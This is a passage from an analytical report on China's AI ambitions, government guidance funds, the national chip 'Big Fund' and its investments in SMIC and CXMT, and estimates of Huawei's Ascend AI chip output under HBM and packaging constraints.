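Xi's own comparisons fit this view. HotNews' *Cum vrea China să domine lumea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of another New York Times report, says he told officials in January 2026 that AI was as revolutionary as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but that China must not let it get out of control. All three inventions transformed economies as they spread over decades. DT Next's *Smart supremacy*, an opinion piece by a writer in Shanghai, claims that most Chinese policymakers don't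 expect superintelligence soon. That may well be true, but the writer cites no survey or named official.

The laboratories are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's Liang speaks openly of building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of what the laboratories want. They are also evidence that Beijing tolerates the goal, though this requires little of the state, because executives in China rarely contradict the Party in public.

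Some government bodies have endorsed general AI too. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, and a month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. The measures dealt largely with compute, training data, large models and their applications. They would help a company making customer service software as much as a laboratory trying to build AGI.

At a technology park outside Beijing in February 2026, Xi said that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. This could suggest something closer to a national AGI project, but the 2017 plan contains almost the same phrase, and Chinese leaders have used it for decades about projects of all kinds. On the same visit, Xi watched a pair of robot hands thread a needle, which fits an interest in factories at least as well as an interest in AGI.

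A better argument comes from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which reads the Five-Year Plan as an attempt to make China the world's dominant technological power and reasons that China can't achieve this without leading in frontier technologies. China's government may therefore end up pursuing the most capable AI even if it cares little about AGI for its own sake. But the argument only shows what China's ambitions would require, and the government may not make those choices.

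Beijing most likely wants adoption now while keeping AGI open as an option. The plan sets percentages and deadlines for adoption that superiors can check. It commits only to exploring general AI and to studying the feasibility of the very large clusters that might train it. Since plans influence officials mainly through what superiors measure, officials will put much less effort into a goal that has no measure.

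If this is right, state direction will do more to increase the use of AI than to advance the best models. Public money will spread chips across many provinces and companies, and growing numbers of users will compete with researchers for compute. Adoption could still help the best models indirectly, because it would bring laboratories revenue that they could spend on training. Chinese timelines would depend mostly on how much money and compute the private laboratories could get.

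None of China's public plans calls for concentrating its advanced chips in one developer, which a government serious about reaching AGI first would probably do. If 12 developers had 50,000 chips each, giving all 600,000 to one of them would multiply its compute by 12 without any new factory. That developer might not be able to use them all efficiently, and China would lose the competition among developers that has served it well, but it would still be one of the fastest ways for the state to narrow the gap with the United States.

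Beijing could pursue such a project in secret, so the plans are not enough to rule it out. More likely signs would be laboratories merging under pressure, leading researchers moving to a state institute, or a very large cluster with a single user. Singer and Sheehan relay reports that provincial authorities screen potential investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders. This suggests that the state sees the company as a strategic asset, but screening investors is far short of taking over its research.

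Even a mistaken belief that China is racing to build AGI could make AGI arrive sooner in the United States, if American developers respond by investing more and spending less time on safety testing.

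## Counting the money in government guidance funds

The 2017 AI plan had no budget of its own, and much of the state's money for AI companies has since come through government guidance funds. These funds take stakes in companies instead of giving grants, so the state shares the profit if a company succeeds. They have become more important as local budgets have tightened. RAND finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or declined since about 2022, while the state increasingly acts as an investor.

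### How a guidance fund works

Money usually passes through several hands before it reaches a company:

1. A sponsor, such as a ministry, province or city, contributes money from its budget and sets a target size for the fund.
2. Other investors promise the rest. Officials call their money "social capital", but many of them are state-owned companies or state banks.
3. The resulting parent fund usually works as a fund of funds, which means that it buys stakes in smaller sub-funds.
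4. A manager, either a state body or a private venture capital firm, runs each sub-fund and chooses companies.
5. The company sells shares to the sub-fund and spends the money.
6. The sub-fund exits by selling its shares, for example after the company goes public, and returns the proceeds to its investors.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, used business registration records to trace the money through up to four layers of ownership and found that 73 percent of it went through intermediate funds. Some cities now limit the layers. Under Jiaxing's fund rules (2025), sub-funds should, as a general principle, invest directly in companies rather than in other funds.

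Local governments often want the funds they back to invest locally. Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a sub-fund on condition that the sub-fund invests 150 million in local companies. If the best chip designer is elsewhere, the manager may have to choose a weaker one or persuade the better one to move. Under Xiamen's fund measures (2025), the city ranks the managers of a 5 billion yuan fund partly by whether their projects settle there, and uses the ranking to decide who gets more money. Moving a company from one city to another adds nothing to China's AI industry, though it helps the mayor of the city that gains the company. In January 2025 the State Council (2025) issued guidelines meant, among other things, to stop local governments from using funds to poach companies from their neighbors.

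Officials call these funds "patient capital". Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but usually work to much shorter horizons because national managers delegate decisions to regional funds and private firms. A sub-fund must sell its stakes before it closes. If an eight-year sub-fund invests in a company in the fund's third year, the company has about five years to go public or find a buyer.

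A buy-back clause can add to the pressure for quick returns. It requires the company, or sometimes its founder, to repurchase the investor's shares with interest if the company misses a target, such as going public within five years. At 8 percent simple interest, a company that took 100 million yuan would owe 140 million after five years. A founder facing that bill has good reason to choose a product that will sell soon over research that might take a decade.

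Companies can miss such a deadline through no fault of their own. After regulators tightened approvals, only about 100 companies went public on mainland exchanges in 2024, down from 313 the year before, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026). Beijing has begun to act against investments that are equity in name but debt in substance. New State Council rules from June 2026 include a crackdown on them, according to the rating agency Dagong (2026).

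### Why headline sums shrink

Reports about guidance funds mix four kinds of money. Announced money is the target size that the sponsor publishes. Committed money is what investors have signed contracts to provide. Paid-in money is what they have transferred so far, usually in installments. Invested money is what the funds have put into companies.

Suppose a province announces a parent fund of 10 billion yuan that is supposed to supply half the money for sub-funds worth 20 billion. The province hopes to raise 20 billion in total, but a newspaper adds the two figures and reports 30 billion, counting the parent fund's 10 billion twice. Subtracting whatever the parent fund has put into the sub-funds removes the double counting at each stage.

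| Stage (billion yuan) | Parent fund | Sub-funds | Simple sum | Counted twice | Actual money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Committed | 8 | 12 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Paid in | 5 | 8 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Invested | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, the parent fund has invested 4 billion yuan in sub-funds, but only the 6 billion that the sub-funds have invested has reached companies. If AI companies receive 23 percent of that, the share that Beraja and colleagues found for government funds, they get about 1.4 billion of the 30 billion in the headline.

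These numbers are invented, but real funds have also fallen far short of their targets. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021) reports that by early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent of the target. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia 2023) also finds that the funds raised significantly less than their targets.

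The gap between announced size and actual capital is particularly large for the national venture capital guidance fund. The NDRC announced 1 trillion yuan, but the fund it later launched with the Ministry of Finance has 100 billion. The trillion is best read as the total the fund is supposed to mobilize, which would require nine yuan from other investors for every yuan the fund contributes.

Wang reports that the fund's three regional sub-funds are registered at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, or 107 to 124 billion together. If the parent fund supplies its full 100 billion to the three, the total is at most 124 billion, of which other investors have promised only 7 to 24 billion. Adding the parent fund's 100 billion to the sub-funds' total would then count the same money twice and give more than 200 billion. Nearly all the money needed to reach 1 trillion would have to come from funds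 further down the chain or from investors who buy shares alongside them.

### Which figures to use

Published totals for guidance funds differ mainly because they measure the funds at different stages. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, reports a sum under management that is little more than a third of the target.

| Figure | What it measures | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.19 trillion yuan (Yang) | Target size of all guidance funds, 2023 | It is a goal |
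| 7.7 trillion yuan, or $1.1 trillion (Wang) | Capital committed over two decades | It covers all industries and includes promises |
| 4.5 trillion yuan (Yang) | Money under management, June 2024 | Some may not have reached companies |
| $184 billion (Beraja and colleagues) | Investment in 9,623 AI companies, 2000–2023 | It uses a very broad definition of AI |
| 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion (Wang) | Size of the national AI fund, set up in January 2025 | It is not yearly spending |
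| 100 billion yuan, or $14 billion (Wang) | Size of the national venture capital guidance fund | It also covers fields such as quantum technology and biopharma |

Even careful outlets can confuse these stages. The Wire China's *Mr Yu's Dream Machine* (2026) reports an estimate that local government funds control 12 trillion yuan in assets. The estimate is so close to Yang's target figure that it probably describes what the funds hoped to raise.

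The $184 billion is the best available figure for money that reached AI companies, because Beraja and colleagues traced it to the companies. But they identified AI companies by searching registration records for keywords such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Their list of 1.4 million AI companies therefore includes suppliers of factory automation as well as laboratories training language models. The average investment was about $19 million per company, which might fund a robotics start-up but not a frontier laboratory's compute.

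The national AI fund also covers far more than frontier models. It is meant for young companies throughout the AI supply chain, from compute and data to robots and self-driving cars. If its managers invested the 60 billion yuan evenly over ten years, they would spend about $820 million a year on all these areas combined.

Private investment in AI in 2024 came to $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The entire national AI fund is therefore smaller than China's private AI investment in that one year, and less than 8 percent of the US figure. The $184 billion is much larger, but it covers more than two decades and a far broader set of companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 23 percent of government funds' money went to AI, only slightly more than the 21 percent for private funds under the same definition.

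State-linked investors' share of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds nevertheless rose from 65 percent in 2019 to 81 percent in 2025, according to calculations by Boullenois and colleagues, who argue that public money has crowded out private investors. Wang gives other reasons for the decline in private money, including US–China tensions and Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 percent of the Chinese venture market in 2018 but about 20 percent in 2023. The state's share would have risen even if the state had merely kept investing while others left, so the increase is weak evidence of crowding out.

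### Does the money help companies?

Beraja and colleagues compared AI companies backed by government funds, by private funds and by neither. They measured how much software each company had produced before receiving investment and by 2023. Private funds chose companies that had already produced three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. But after the investment, output at the government-backed companies grew by around 500 percent, faster than at the privately backed ones.

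Government-backed companies' software output grew faster partly because it started lower. A company that goes from 2 programs to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 24 grows by 300 percent but adds more programs. Privately backed companies still produced more software in total. Government funds may also have picked companies that were about to grow anyway, and the amount of software a company produces is a poor guide to the quality of its AI.

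The study also found that about 71 percent of the AI companies that received both government and private investment got the government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. This suggests that they valued the government's choice of company and not just its cash, perhaps because it showed which companies officials were likely to support later. But only about a fifth of the government funds' AI transactions were direct. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, concludes that it remains unclear whether the gains justify the investment.

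Research on cash subsidies is more discouraging. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018, when the subsidies these companies reported rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. They first estimated each company's productivity from

y = α + βl + γk + δm + ε

where y is sales, l is workers, k is assets and m is materials and other purchased inputs, all in logarithms. The remainder, ε, is the part of sales that the inputs don't explain. If two companies in the same industry have the same inputs but one sells 10 percent more, it is about 10 percent more productive.

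They then tested whether productive companies received more subsidies and whether companies became more productive afterward, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Subsidies tended to go to larger but less productive companies, and productivity fell slightly after companies received them. Even subsidies labeled as support for research and innovation had no significant effect on productivity. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy and fell the next year, possibly because companies hired people temporarily to qualify for the subsidy.

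Interviews with managers and consultants suggested one reason for these results. Many companies paid brokers a commission to find subsidies and prepare the applications, so a company could collect the money without changing its plans or even knowing what the subsidy was for.

These findings apply only indirectly to guidance funds. Branstetter and colleagues studied cash grants to listed companies, while guidance funds buy shares and often invest in younger companies. A fund manager who owns part of a company has more reason to care whether it succeeds than an official handing out grants. The researchers also describe their analysis as largely descriptive, so it doesn't prove that subsidies caused the decline. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that officials are good at choosing companies.

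Branstetter and colleagues review several studies of Innofund, a national program of grants to small technology companies, and the results are mixed. One group of researchers found that the program increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Another group used the program's internal records to compare applicants just above and below the funding cutoff, and found no improvement in survival, patents or later venture funding. The second finding is more convincing because companies near the cutoff should be similar apart from the grant.

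### Is waste the price of many entrants?

Wang argues that the signs of a bubble in Chinese AI may simply be effects of industrial policy. In this view, officials can't predict which companies will succeed, so the state should help many start, accept that most will fail and let competition select the few whose success pays for the rest. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, a figure cited by investors who fear a bubble. That is less than 6 percent of the 1.4 million that Beraja and colleagues counted, so it is weak evidence of either a bubble or unusual waste.

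The argument works only if government funds support companies that private investors would have missed. Some do, since they invest more in poorer provinces and in companies with weaker records. But companies that also received private money accounted for 52 percent of the government funds' investment. Boullenois and colleagues add that fund managers faced strict audits and low tolerance for losses, so they often chose large, politically connected or late-stage companies.

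Weak companies also have to be allowed to fail, because competition can't select the best companies if local governments keep rescuing the others. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* generally favors the state's shift to buying shares, but it concedes that government funds can prop up businesses that should close.

The winners must then be valuable enough to cover the losses. If one in a hundred of the 9,623 AI companies succeeded, each winner would have to create about $1.9 billion in value to cover the $184 billion, counting only value that would not have existed without the state's money. Howell (2017), in *Picking Winners in China*, looked for evidence that a few big successes might justify lower average efficiency and found none. The same study found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries even as they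 reduced economic performance. A government that mainly wants better technology might accept that trade. A study of past subsidies could also miss a single exceptional company, and supporters can point to the memory maker CXMT, which the city of Hefei backed early. DeepSeek is a weaker example because it built the models that made it famous without outside investors.

In frontier AI, a weak state-backed company can also tie up scarce chips that a better developer would have used, and more money does little to replace them.

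Beijing now wants fewer funds. Dagong reports that the June 2026 rules in principle bar counties from setting up new ones and require officials to merge those that overlap or perform poorly. This should reduce duplication, but it could also close some of the local funds that were good at choosing companies. Beraja and colleagues found that AI companies backed by government funds from their own region later produced significantly more software than those backed by government funds from elsewhere.

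## Tracing the national chip fund from investment to output

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is the largest government guidance fund for chips. The State Council proposed it in June 2014, and it has raised money three times. Its investments are easier to trace than those of the thousands of local funds because it has put large sums into a few companies.

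| Phase | Money raised | Main shareholders | Goal | Main holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Ministry of Finance (37%), China Development Bank (22%), China Tobacco (11%) | Expand chip production quickly and buy companies | Foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, memory maker YMTC, packaging companies JCET and Tongfu |
| Two (2019) | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | Ministry of Finance, state-owned companies, local governments | Add factories and make the supply chain less exposed to US restrictions | SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC, memory maker CXMT |
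| Three (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Ministry of Finance, six state banks (33% together), local investment firms | Strengthen equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips | Small stakes in toolmakers, packaging companies and AI chip designers |

Fortune (2024) notes that phase three is roughly as large as the $53 billion of incentives in the US CHIPS Act. Other sources give smaller sums for phase one because they measure registered capital or money promised to projects. Chinascope lists phase one's registered capital as 98.72 billion yuan. I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China* reports that phase one had promised 100.3 billion yuan to 55 projects by September 2017. Phase three also helped set up the national AI fund, so adding that fund's 60 billion yuan to the Big Fund's total counts some money twice.

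Phase one put 60 to 70 percent of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials, according to the market researcher TrendForce (2025). This was the fastest way to increase production as long as Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, but it did little to prepare China for losing access to them. Phase two still put about three quarters of its money into factories, although Washington had by then begun restricting Huawei.

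### Phase three and the new funds of 2026

Phase three is spending on what the earlier phases neglected. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), an August report that relays the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, describes three groups of investments:

- In packaging and chip designs, the fund bought 18 percent of a Hefei company that joins several small chips into one package. It also paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of a company with designs for processing images in cars.
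- In equipment and materials, its most active area, it put 450 million yuan into a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech. The subsidiary develops machines that bond the layers of an HBM stack.
- In AI chips, it backed YunSilicon, which makes chips that connect processors, TsingMicro, whose chips do calculations inside memory, and a designer of general-purpose AI processors.

Chinascope reported in 2024 that analysts expected phase three to invest in HBM itself, but the only HBM investment in TrendForce's account is in bonding machines. The two deals with published prices total 750 million yuan, about 0.2 percent of the phase's capital. Phase two invested 14 times that total in SMIC in a single deal.

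Young toolmakers can't put money to use as quickly as factories can. Piotech's subsidiary had revenue of 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37.5 million yuan. A much larger investment would not speed up the development of its machines proportionally. Phase three may therefore have chosen better targets than the earlier phases and still take longer to affect chip output.

Other state investors have set up chip funds. TrendForce reports that Shenzhen launched a 10 billion yuan fund in July 2026 and that Wuhan also started one. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan fund from the state insurer China Life, announced just after the Party's main theoretical journal ran three commentaries in favor of patient capital. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) covers a 3.91 billion yuan fund. CXMT, which grew with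 state money and now finances other companies, holds 30 percent of it, a Shanghai state investor 20 percent, Alibaba 10.2 percent and the toolmaker AMEC 7.7 percent. Excluding Wuhan's, these funds total about 19 billion yuan, a small addition to the Big Fund.

### SMIC

In 2020 the fund's second phase made its largest single investment, $1.5 billion in a SMIC plant. This and money from other investors raised the plant's registered capital from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

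The money went into the company that owns the plant, not into SMIC as a whole. SMIC runs the plant, while the state investors pay part of the cost and bear part of any loss. Sharing losses matters because chipmaking machines lose value whether or not a plant has customers. A plant that buys $5 billion of machines and writes them off evenly over five years has a $1 billion expense each year before it sells a chip. Private shareholders may not tolerate several years of that expense.

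The Big Fund can later exchange its stake in a plant for shares that are easier to sell. In 2025 SMIC announced that it would take full ownership of SMNC, another of its plant companies, by issuing its own shares to five investors, including the Big Fund.

The investment in SMIC has helped China's AI developers, because SMIC manufactures the processors in Huawei's AI chips. SMIC could also afford an EUV lithography machine and ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed ASML to deliver it.

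### CXMT

CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that when the company started in 2016, state-owned investors from the city of Hefei paid for about 80 percent of its first project. CXMT produced its first mainstream chip in 2019, according to leonliao's *CXMT IPO*.

CXMT then needed far more money. DRAM prices fell 44 percent in 2023, according to saranormous's English translation of the company's prospectus, and CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan that year on revenue of 9.1 billion. The Big Fund still invested 14.56 billion yuan in one of CXMT's plant companies in 2023, for a third of the registered capital, though few private investors would have done so at the bottom of the market.

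CXMT needed far more financing from 2023 to 2025 than the 21.13 billion yuan it lost in total. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it spent 185.2 billion yuan on research and capital investment in those years, about twice its revenue. Research accounted for 20.6 billion of this, according to China Securities Journal (2026), and the other 165 billion or so went into factories and machines.

The Big Fund was one of CXMT's many backers. Douglas Research Insights lists state asset managers from Anhui, Beijing and Guangdong, several banks, Alibaba's cloud business and the chip designer GigaDevice. CXMT also had liabilities of 197 billion yuan by March 2026, equal to about half its assets.

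CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026. It had sought 29.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Tech Buzz China breaks this down into 13 billion for better DRAM technology, 7.5 billion for production lines and 9 billion for research on future memory. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan, according to Business Standard's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's sales soar almost 10-fold amid memory crunch*, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day of trading.

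### How much of the profit comes from the shortage?

CXMT made only a small profit in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips*. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 132 billion yuan.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Profit for shareholders (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 61.8 | 1.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 |
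| April–June 2026 | 99.5 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 118.7 | 54.4 |

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production toward HBM for AI processors, causing a global shortage of ordinary DRAM. CXMT credits its growth largely to this shortage. In Global Times' *CXMT's nine-month revenue surges over 700%* (2026), the analyst Xiang Ligang calls rising prices the main cause of the growth and warns that such profits won't last indefinitely.

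CXMT's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much the shortage adds to its profit. The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026) gives a gross margin of 89.53 percent for the third quarter, so the chips CXMT sold for 118.7 billion yuan cost about 12.4 billion to make. That left a gross profit of 106.3 billion before research, taxes and other costs. The same chips would have earned a gross profit of 8.3 billion at a 40 percent margin, or 18.6 billion at 60 percent. If a normal margin lies in that range, the shortage accounts for more than four fifths of the gross profit. The range is generous to CXMT, whose gross margin was slightly negative in 2022 and 2023.

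Market shares support this estimate. CXMT's revenue more than tripled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from about 30 billion yuan to 99.5 billion, but its share of world DRAM sales did not grow. Its share was 7.67 percent in the fourth quarter, and Global Times' *CXMT H1 revenue up 873.64% year-on-year; net profit tops 77 billion yuan* (2026) reports 7 percent for the second. Its competitors' sales must therefore have grown about as fast, and no industry can triple its output in six months. In the first quarter of 2026, net profit was about 77 percent of revenue at SK Hynix, which had no help from Hefei, while the net profit attributable to CXMT's shareholders was 49 percent of its revenue.

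The state's contribution is clearer before the boom. CXMT's market share rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which required factories that its investors had financed through years of losses. Its costs are falling too. In September 2026 it began mass production with a new process that gets at least 50 percent more chips from each wafer.

Even temporary profits can make CXMT independent of state funds. It held 285 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, enough to pay for research and investment at its 2023–2025 rate for more than four years. The state's gains are also large on paper. Goldman Sachs figures cited by Business Standard imply that CXMT was worth about 3.6 trillion yuan in August, and by the end of October its shares had fallen 32 percent from their August peak. At that price, phase two's stake of about 8.73 percent would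 be worth roughly 200 billion yuan, about as much as the entire phase raised.

Supporters of China's industrial policy hope that rare winners like this one will pay for the failures. But the stake's value depends on DRAM prices, and the Big Fund probably couldn't sell so many shares without pushing the price down.

CXMT's financial success may not bring China more AI chips. China is short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those chips need, and only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's newest HBM chips work, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. As long as ordinary DRAM earns a margin near 90 percent, CXMT has a commercial reason to use its wafers for that instead. The state may have to press the company to make HBM, the product AI developers need most.

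### The failures

The best-known failure, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), was a local project, not a Big Fund investment. Its founders had no record in chipmaking. In 2017 they promised a 128 billion yuan factory for advanced chips, and later hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. The project had spent about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019 and then ran out of money. The district government took it over in 2020 and dismissed the staff in 2021, before the factory had made any commercial chips. After the collapse began, the NDRC warned that officials who backed such projects would have to answer for heavy losses.

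Tsinghua Unigroup was a more serious case because the Big Fund had supported it. It bought the chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA and helped found YMTC, funding its expansion largely with debt. By 2020 it owed about 200 billion yuan, and that November it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond. State-backed investors took it over in 2022 for 60 billion yuan, and a court later gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. The debts don't measure the loss, because creditors recovered part of their money and the useful businesses survived. YMTC still makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, and is preparing to go public.

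Corruption also reached the Big Fund. In July 2022 the Party's discipline commission began investigating its chief, Ding Wenwu, and several current and former executives of the company that manages its money. The fund largely stopped investing for several months, a damaging delay in the year of the October export controls. It resumed in early 2023, chose Zhang Xin as its new head in March and invested about 13 billion yuan in YMTC that year. Phase three invests through separate vehicles for packaging, equipment and AI chips, which makes it less dependent on one group of managers, though the scandal may not be why it was set up this way.

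Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, report that many Chinese analysts regard overcapacity as intentional inefficiency, an argument much like Wang's about AI start-ups. This argument may hold for makers of ordinary chips, but it doesn't excuse HSMC, because competition can't select among factories that never open. A basic check of the HSMC founders' experience would have saved much of the money.

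### What equity can buy

The Big Fund is small compared with what the leading companies spend every year.

| | Capital spending per year | Research spending per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, 2024 | about $30 billion | about $6 billion |
| SK Hynix, 2024 | about $12 billion | about $4 billion |
| ASML, 2024 | about $2 billion | about $5 billion |
| CXMT, average for 2023–2025 | about $7.6 billion | about $1 billion |

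If phase three invested all its money within five years, it would spend about $9.5 billion a year across the whole industry. TSMC spent almost four times as much in 2024, and its budget has grown since. The three phases together raised about $96 billion over a decade. The industry association SEMI expected chipmakers worldwide to spend $107 billion in 2025 alone on equipment for factories that use 300-millimeter wafers, the standard size for advanced chips.

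A fund can still be useful with a smaller budget than TSMC's. Companies don't have to repay its equity by a fixed date, so they can keep building when prices fall and banks are reluctant to lend. CXMT took about nine years from its founding to earn an annual profit, longer than many guidance funds allow. State shareholders can also attract loans and private money, as they did for CXMT. Equity therefore works best when a company can buy the machines and mainly needs time to learn to use them.

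Export controls remove the first of those conditions, and money alone can't restore it. Phase three could easily match ASML's research budget. But ASML and its suppliers also rely on decades of experience, much of it tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A fund can hire people with this knowledge, but HSMC's recruitment of a famous TSMC veteran shows how little one person can do without a capable team.

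### The self-sufficiency targets

China missed both of its original targets, which were to make 40 percent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* associates these targets with the fund. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied about 16 percent of the country's chip market by value in 2020. Companies headquartered in China supplied only about 6 percent, because foreign companies owned many of the factories.

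Self-sufficiency figures also depend on whether the measure is the number of chips or their value. If China made 70 chips worth 1 yuan each and imported 30 worth 100 yuan each, it would be 70 percent self-sufficient by number and about 2 percent by value. Neither figure would show whether China could make AI chips.

Duchâtel and colleagues find that chips are the only one of the ten priority areas in Made in China 2025 where China missed its targets. This is weaker evidence that US restrictions work than some analysts think. The restrictions may have contributed to the 2025 shortfall, but they can't explain most of the 2020 one, which came nearly two years before the October 2022 controls. The 2020 target was probably unrealistic, given how long it takes to build a chip company even with generous funding.

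Before China adopted its current Five-Year Plan, Duchâtel and colleagues listed several expected goals for 2030, including annual production of 600 billion chips and half of the world's capacity for older types of chips. The published plan has no such headline target. China could reach both goals without producing any more AI chips than it does now.

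## Estimating how many AI chips China can make

A count of all the chips a country makes is a poor guide to its supply of AI chips, because each AI chip needs several scarce parts at once. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, combines two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with eight HBM stacks in one package. A short formula gives the number of working chips:

chips = p × min(D/2, H/8, A)

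D is the number of working dies, H is the number of working HBM stacks, A is the number of chips the packaging lines can assemble, and p is the packaging yield. D and H already account for their own yields. For example, D is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the share of dies that work.

Suppose Huawei has 2 million working dies, 7 million working HBM3 stacks and enough packaging lines. The dies are enough for 1 million chips, but the memory limits production to 875,000. At a packaging yield of 70 percent, Huawei would end up with roughly 600,000 working chips.

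| Case | Dies (million) | HBM stacks (million) | Packaging yield | Working chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2 | 7 | 70% | 612,500 |
| Half the HBM | 2 | 3.5 | 70% | 306,250 |
| Half the HBM, twice the dies | 4 | 3.5 | 70% | 306,250 |
| Half the HBM, better packaging | 2 | 3.5 | 90% | 393,750 |

Halving the HBM supply halves chip output, even if more dies are available. Better packaging yields increase output because each failed package wastes two good dies and eight good HBM stacks.

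The result is close to what Huawei planned. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that the company aimed for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. Since 1.6 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Cs, the plan required a packaging yield of at least 75 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes a yield of 80 percent, which would raise the example's result to 700,000.

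The 7 million stacks are the least certain input. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung shipped about that many to China in one month, between the announcement of the US limits on HBM in December 2024 and their enforcement. China had bought 13 million foreign stacks in all. Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese factories will make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 175,000 910Cs at a 70 percent packaging yield.

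### Where the chips of 2026 come from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
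| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Huawei's total equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI chip production at about 80 percent, which implies that all Chinese designers together would make around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. This is the best single figure for current production, but Epoch AI acknowledges that its number for smuggled memory is speculative. It inferred the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

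In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted a much worse 2026, with Huawei making only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs unless it got more foreign HBM. They considered the slower memory found in phones and graphics cards unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Huawei instead designed the 950PR around memory of roughly this kind, and half of its 2026 chips use it. The formula works only for a fixed design, and a company short of one part can redesign the chip. The 950PR is less useful than a chip with HBM, though, so the number of chips overstates how far Huawei has escaped the shortage.

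### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC has to print its finest patterns with immersion DUV machines. The wavelength of the light limits how close together a machine can print two lines in one exposure:

smallest distance between line centers = 2 × k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25. With λ at 193 nanometers and NA at 1.35, the limit for immersion DUV is about 72 nanometers. The closest lines on a "7 nm" chip are around 40 nanometers apart (the name is a marketing label and doesn't measure any part of the chip). EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so an EUV machine can print such lines in one exposure.

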